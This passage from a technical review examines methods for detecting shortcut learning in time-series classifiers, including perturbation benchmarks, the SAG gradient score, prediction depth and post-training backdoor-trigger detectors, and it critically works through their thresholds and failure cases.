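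In the same year, Schlegel and Keim, in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, recommended KernelSHAP. On FordB, replacing the values it scored highest changed 3,472 of 3,636 predictions. They did not test Shapley value sampling, but the two studies still disagree about how KernelSHAP compares with integrated gradients. Two differences in method probably explain this. Turbé and colleagues had trained their networks on partly corrupted series, so the replaced values resembled the training data, while the networks of Schlegel and Keim may have changed their predictions because the altered series were unlike anything in training. Schlegel and Keim also replaced up to 75% of the values and counted a change of prediction at any point, whereas the measure used by Turbé and colleagues gives higher scores to methods whose first few replacements already have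 a large effect. On another dataset, FordA, the best method changed when Schlegel and Keim replaced values with zeros instead of unusually low numbers.

Turbé and colleagues also found that the scores are more reliable for ranking time steps than for measuring how much each one contributes. A time step with a score of 0.1 usually matters more than one with 0.05, but it does not necessarily account for 10% of an output of 1. Showing that a click accounts for 60% of a model's decision would need other evidence.

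None of these benchmarks measures how often a method helps an auditor find an unknown shortcut. The cough experiment and the audio pipeline come closer to testing this, but in both the researchers knew what they were looking for.

### Cues that attributions miss

Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations of image classifiers may fail to reveal a spurious cue that nobody suspects. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, name some cues that are hard to see in an attribution map, such as a change of scale or position, and point out that a map cannot highlight a missing feature. A similar problem arises in time series when someone stretches a gesture recording to a standard length. The smoothness that reveals the stretching is present throughout the recording, so no time step stands out.

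With a baseline of zero, a missing spike gets an attribution of about 0, even when its absence is the main reason for a negative classification, as in the linear classifier trained with a spike of 10. The first step has a weight of 10.2 in that classifier. With a baseline of 5, the average first value over both classes, the attribution becomes (0 − 5) × 10.2 = −51, which makes the cue obvious. The auditor can expose the cue by trying several baselines or by explaining series from both classes.

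Bender and colleagues use a different kind of explanation called a counterfactual, which is a realistic, slightly altered input that changes the model's prediction. A person then judges whether the alteration also changed the true class. If adding a click to the recording of a pointed finger changes the model's prediction to "gun", a person can see the mistake without knowing anything about machine learning. The method uses image generators, so a time-series version would need a model that generates equally convincing sensor data.

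Even when an explanation is accurate, a person must still judge whether the feature it identifies is a shortcut or a legitimate sign. Anders and colleagues write that this often depends on expert knowledge and on what one expects the model to do. Cardiologists could settle whether the mean of a heartbeat is informative, but Schlegel and Keim had no such help with FordB. They suspected from the way predictions changed that their network had learned a fixed range of values for one class and assigned everything else to the other, but they call this speculation. Their network was 99% accurate in training and 70% in testing, a gap that could just as well come from overfitting or from the known difference between FordB's training and test data.

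## Detection from gradients on the training data alone

With attribution maps, a person still has to notice a suspicious peak. Ibarra and colleagues replaced that step with the Shortcut Aggregate Gradient (SAG) score, which is calculated from a trained network and its training data and gives one number per class. A high number means the loss is sensitive mainly to a single time step.

### From input gradients to one number per class

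The calculation starts with the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss for each training series. For every time step t, one averages these gradients over the nₖ series of class k and drops the sign:

δₜ,ₖ = | (1/nₖ) Σᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢₜ |,

where xᵢₜ is the value of series i at step t. The score is the largest of these numbers as a share of their sum:

SAG(k) = maxₜ δₜ,ₖ / Σₜ δₜ,ₖ.

Ibarra and colleagues report a shortcut if any class's score exceeds 0.15, and they list the classes above that threshold as affected.

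As an example, take a class with two series of five points and a network that reacts strongly to the first point.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, series A | −0.42 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Gradient, series B | −0.38 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Average without its sign | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The last row adds up to 0.50, so the score is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If the average were 0.10 at every step, the score would be 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, which is the lowest possible score for five points and still above the threshold. The lowest score for a series of m points is 1/m, so a threshold of 0.15 makes sense only for series of at least seven points. GunPoint series have 150 points, so flat gradients give a score of 0.0067.

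Dividing by the sum removes the overall size of the gradients. This matters because a network that classifies its training data confidently has a very small loss and therefore very small gradients, whichever features it relies on.

In the linear classifier with 100 points from the theory section, the gradient of every series is proportional to the weights, so the score is the largest weight divided by the sum of all weights. Without a spike, all weights are equal and the score is 0.01. With the spike of 10, the score is 10.2/30 = 0.34. With the spike of 3, it is 3.2/23 = 0.139, just below the threshold, although that classifier classifies only 25% of positive series correctly once the spike is removed.

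A linear classifier gives both classes the same score, so the score cannot show which class contains the spike. In a network with ReLU units the scores can differ, because a unit that responds only to a spike passes a gradient back only from the series that contain one. On GunPoint, a ResNet18 trained on the original data gave the two classes scores of 0.035 and 0.036. When it was trained on data with a spike planted in one class, that class scored 0.218 and the other 0.047.

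### Results on the 24 affected datasets

Ibarra and colleagues calculated the score for two networks per dataset, one trained on the original series and one on the series with a planted spike.

| Training data | Class | Scores above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | 0 of 24 |
| Original | Positive | 0 of 24 |
| With spike | Negative (unchanged) | 4 of 24 |
| With spike | Positive (spike added) | 19 of 24 |

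They describe the method as free of false positives, which is true of the networks trained on the original data. In the datasets with a spike, however, the untouched class also exceeded the threshold in Ham, ItalyPowerDemand, PowerCons and SharePriceIncrease. The positive class exceeded it in these datasets too, so the method was right to flag them, but it flagged both classes. In SharePriceIncrease, the untouched class scored higher than the positive class, at 0.257 against 0.199. The method singled out the right class in 15 of the 24 datasets.

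The four high scores may still describe the networks correctly. If a network treats a missing spike as evidence for the negative class, the first step matters in both classes.

The score missed the planted class in five datasets.

| Dataset | Training series | Positive class, original data | Positive class, with spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 28 | 0.031 | 0.112 |
| DodgerLoopWeekend | 20 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
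| ECG200 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| Epilepsy2 | 80 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| MoteStrain | 20 | 0.082 | 0.136 |

In four of the five, the score rose to between 1.6 and 3.6 times its value on the original data. The gradients had become more concentrated, but not enough for the score to cross the threshold. A user who suspects a shortcut would not see this rise, because they have only the affected data. In the fifth, DodgerLoopWeekend, the score fell. Perhaps that network used the spike in a way that the average hides, or its test loss rose for another reason.

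With 24 datasets, the detection rate of 79% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 91%. Zero false alarms among 24 clean-trained networks is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. If 10 of 100 datasets contained a point shortcut, the method would find about eight of them. It would also wrongly flag about eleven of the other 90 if the false-alarm rate were 12%, or about two if it were 2%.

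The published counts also do not depend on where the peak lies. A high score caused by the fortieth time step would count as a success, even though the spike was at the first. For GunPoint, Ibarra and colleagues show that the peak was in roughly the right place.

### What "without clean classes" means

Ibarra and colleagues say that their method needs neither test data nor clean training classes. An auditor could use a clean class, one known to be free of the shortcut, as a standard of comparison. The abstract describes the method as "based on other class", but the formula for each class uses nothing from the other classes, and the threshold is a fixed number. The score can therefore be calculated even if every class has its own shortcut.

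Evaluating the method did require test data, because Ibarra and colleagues chose the 24 datasets by the loss on unaltered test series. They report no scores for the other 16 datasets. Scores for the networks trained on the original versions of those 16 would still have been useful, because they would have raised the number of clean networks from 24 to 40.

Clean data may also have influenced the choice of threshold. Ibarra and colleagues don't mention using separate datasets to choose 0.15. The highest score on original data was 0.1457, for one class of ItalyPowerDemand, and the lowest score among the 19 detected classes was 0.1749, for Lightning2. Any threshold between these two values gives the same 19 detections and no false alarms, but finding this range requires scores from networks trained on clean data. A threshold of 0.11 would have flagged 22 of the 24 datasets with a spike, with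 one false alarm, and a user without clean data has no basis for choosing between 0.11 and 0.15.

The right threshold probably also depends on the network, and Ibarra and colleagues tested only one architecture. A network that used only the spike and reacted only to the first time step would score 1, but the highest score in the study was 0.34. One likely reason is that convolutional filters spread the gradient over neighbouring steps. At the start of a series with zero padding, the filter (−1, 2, −1) computes 2x₁ − x₂, so the first step gets only two thirds of the gradient even if the network uses nothing else. Wider filters and more layers can spread it further.

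### Why series length matters

Flat gradients give the lowest possible peak score, which is 1/m for a series of m time steps, so shorter series have a higher minimum. The minimum is 0.042 for ItalyPowerDemand, which has 24 time steps, and 0.001 for WormsTwoClass, which has 900. On the original data, ItalyPowerDemand had the highest peak score of the 24 datasets and WormsTwoClass had the lowest.

One correction is to multiply the score by the length, which gives the ratio of the peak to the average. The table gives this ratio for five datasets, using the class with the higher score for the original data and the positive class for the data with a spike.

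| Dataset | Length | Original data, score × length | With spike, score × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| GunPoint | 150 | 5.3 | 32.6 |
| FreezerRegularTrain | 301 | 31.2 | 96.6 |
| BeetleFly | 512 | 33.9 | 102.1 |
| WormsTwoClass | 900 | 10.1 | 269.6 |

No single threshold works on this scale either. A threshold low enough to detect the spike in ItalyPowerDemand, below 6.0, would cause false alarms on 17 of the 24 clean-trained networks. Avoiding all false alarms would require a threshold above 33.9, which would detect only 11 of the 24 planted classes, none of them in GunPoint. The uncorrected score does better on these datasets.

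A learned spike takes up a similar share of the gradient in short and long series, mostly between 0.17 and 0.34. On clean data, the share falls with series length m, but more slowly than 1/m. For example, WormsTwoClass series are about 38 times as long as ItalyPowerDemand series, but their share on clean data is only 13 times smaller.

### Cues that the score should miss

Ibarra and colleagues tested only spikes at the first time step. For other cues, the formula itself allows some predictions.

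If a network relies equally on seven neighbouring time steps and on nothing else, each step has one seventh of the gradient, and the score is 0.143. Longer intervals give lower scores. A linear classifier whose weights follow a sine wave, as for a hum, scores about π/(2m), or 0.010 for a series of m = 150 points. One whose weights follow a straight line through zero, as for a drift, scores about 2/m, or 0.013. Both scores are well below the 0.035 of the clean GunPoint network, so a model that depended entirely on a hum or a drift would seem less reliant on a shortcut than one trained on clean data.

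A spike whose position varies poses a similar problem. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and one with a meaningless square pattern. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so they relied on the digit. Their input gradients still highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

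Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer, in a setting where the informative feature can appear in any of several places. They showed that there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, for every input, is equally large in all of these places and zero elsewhere. With k possible time steps, the SAG score would then be 1/k, which is below 0.15 when k is seven or more. Training the network to resist small adversarial changes made its gradients follow the true position in each image, but the score would still be 1/k for a class in which the spike is equally often at each of k steps, because it averages over the class.

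The average can also cancel a cue completely. Suppose the first value is +10 in half of the positive series and −10 in the other half, and the network detects large values of either sign. Raising this value lowers the loss for the +10 series and increases it for the −10 series. Gradients of −0.4 and +0.4 average to zero, so the most important time step disappears from the score. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent this, but it would also keep the random variation at other steps that signed averaging cancels out.

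An imperfect cue may be missed because the loss gradient gives more weight to hard cases. Suppose 23 of 25 positive series contain the spike and the network gives them a probability of 0.999, but gives the other two only 0.6. Each series is weighted by one minus its probability, so the two without the spike have a total weight of 0.8 and the 23 with it only 0.023. The average gradient then depends almost entirely on the two series without the spike. If the network detects spikes with a unit that is inactive in those two series, the peak disappears. Using the gradient of the output before it is converted to a probability would remove this weighting.

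### Narrow features that belong to the task

Like the gradients it is based on, the score cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature. In the linear example, a real difference of 10 units at one time step produces the same weights as the planted spike, and so the same score of 0.34.

A legitimate feature concentrated at one or two time steps might push a network's score above the threshold, particularly in closely aligned archive data. The network trained on the original FreezerRegularTrain, where the intended signal lies in a short region of the curve, scored 0.104. This was below the threshold but was the second-highest clean result, after ItalyPowerDemand.

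A simple test on artificial series without shortcuts, with intended signals one, three or ten steps wide, would show at what width false alarms begin. Ibarra and colleagues report no such test, and there appears to be no published follow-up to the SAG score as of October 2026. For now, a score above 0.15 is a good reason to look at the time step with the largest gradient and find out how that part of the recording was produced.

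### The order in which a network learns

Other researchers look for shortcuts by measuring how quickly a network learns each training sample. The cue does not have to occur at a fixed time step, so this method could in principle reveal a hum or a moving spike.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli et al., 2023) uses prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to classify a sample. At each layer, the method compares the network's representation of the sample with those of other training samples and predicts the label of its nearest neighbours. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this prediction no longer changes. If the label is already clear after the first layer, the network is using a very easy feature.

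They planted a white patch in images of Japanese characters, with a different position for each of the ten classes. The mean prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and accuracy on images without the patch was about 8%, compared with 98% for a network trained without it. A more realistic test used chest X-rays to detect collapsed lungs, for which many patients had already been treated with a chest drain. The mean prediction depth was 53.43 when all the ill patients had a drain and 75.33 when none did. In the datasets with easy spurious features, a suspicious peak appeared in the early layers within two passes through the training data, while the accuracy curves showed nothing unusual.

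They also tested the premise that only easy cues do harm. They stacked two small images that each predicted the class perfectly and treated the upper one as the spurious feature. When the upper image was harder, the network kept at least 98% of its accuracy after they blanked it. When it was easier, accuracy fell to about 50% in two cases and to 69% in a third, where results varied widely between runs.

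Calculating prediction depth requires only the network and training data, but interpreting it requires judging how hard the task should be. Murali and colleagues considered early peaks suspicious in chest X-rays because radiologists find the diagnosis difficult. In their tests, handwritten zeros and ones had a mean depth of 2.2 without any shortcut because the digits are easy to tell apart. GunPoint is also easy for current classifiers, so a low depth there would be weak evidence of a shortcut. Murali and colleagues tested only images, and their method has no equivalent of the 0.15 threshold.

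Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, applied the same idea to time series, although for a different purpose. They wanted to protect networks against backdoor attacks, in which someone adds a trigger pattern to a few training samples and gives them a false label so that the network later obeys the trigger. They attached a second, shallow classifier to the early layers of the network, trained it for a few passes and measured how fast the loss of each sample fell:

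Δℓ = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁)/(i − 1)²,

where Lᵢ is the loss after pass i and the sum starts at i = 2. The division gives early drops more weight. If the loss of one sample falls from 0.69 to 0.10 and then to 0.05, the result is −0.59 − 0.05/4 = −0.60. For a sample that goes from 0.69 to 0.60 and 0.45, it is −0.13. The 20% of samples with the steepest drops go into a suspect group.

This fixed share is based on the assumption that fewer than 20% of the training samples carry the trigger. In the experiments of Ibarra and colleagues, every positive series had a spike, so in a balanced dataset half of the training series would have one. Even if the suspect group contained only spiked series, 37.5% of the remaining series would still have the spike. The method also sets aside 20% of the samples when the data are clean, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that easy, harmless samples can end up in the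 group. The method is meant to limit damage during training and does not by itself establish that anything is wrong with the data.

*Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of network-traffic classifiers, mentions two earlier methods that also assume shortcuts are easy to learn. One trains an auxiliary model to pick out the samples that follow the shortcut, and the other groups samples by how the network represents them early in training. Like SpRAy, this grouping works only if some samples of the class lack the cue. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) groups explanations of training images to filter out images with an artefact, and it has the same limitation.

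### Searches for planted triggers

A deliberately planted trigger resembles a point shortcut, and many papers describe how to detect such triggers in a trained network. Most of these methods calculate a statistic for each class and look for an outlier, assuming that the other classes are clean.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, search for the input that makes the network favour a given class most strongly over all others. A trigger looks the same in every affected sample, while ordinary features such as the shapes of birds vary. The network therefore tends to overfit the trigger, and its class can reach an unusually large margin. They set aside the class with the largest margin, fit a probability distribution to the margins of the rest and calculate how surprising the largest one is:

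p = 1 − H(r)ᴷ⁻¹,

where r is the largest margin, H(r) is the probability of a smaller margin under the fitted distribution and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and H(r) = 0.999, p is 0.009, which is below their limit of 0.05, so they would report a trigger. The method needs no data at all, only the network.

Their comparison would fail in many of the cases discussed so far. Kraus and colleagues gave every class its own sine pattern, so no class would necessarily stand out. The datasets of Ibarra and colleagues all have two classes, which leaves only one margin for estimating the distribution. The SAG score avoids both problems by judging each class separately, but this requires a fixed threshold that may not suit other data.

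In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) judge each class separately, using a threshold derived from theory. For each sample of a class, they look for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. They then apply this change to other samples of the same class and count how many of their predictions also change. A minimal change made for one sample rarely works for another unless the network has learned a trigger, in which case a single small change works for nearly all of them. The threshold is one half regardless of the type of data, whereas thresholds for some earlier methods vary with image size, much as the SAG score varies with series length.

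For a planted spike, the equivalent test would add a small disturbance to negative series and check whether the classifier then labels most of them positive. These could be negative training series without the spike. Xiang and colleagues used a small set of samples known to be free of triggers and tested their method on six image datasets, so its value for sensor data is unknown.

Accidental shortcuts are also harder to detect than triggers. An attacker usually adds the trigger to samples from other classes and relabels them, so the trigger is the only thing in those samples that supports the label. Anders and colleagues note that an accidental cue almost always appears together with genuine signs of the class and therefore influences the network less. They describe spectral signatures, a detection method that finds the direction in which the network's representations of a class vary most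 and picks out the samples farthest along it. This method finds samples that do not fit their class, such as relabelled ones. It is less likely to find a correctly labelled gun draw with a click at the start, because that sample fits its class well, particularly if all the other gun draws have the click too.

Legitimate features cause the same difficulty here as for the SAG score. Wang and colleagues note that a natural feature shared by nearly all samples of a class can be almost indistinguishable from a planted trigger, and they call a general solution an open problem. There is little evidence either way for time series. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for forecasting models, describes backdoor defences for time series as largely unexplored and names Jiang and colleagues' work as a representative effort for classifiers.
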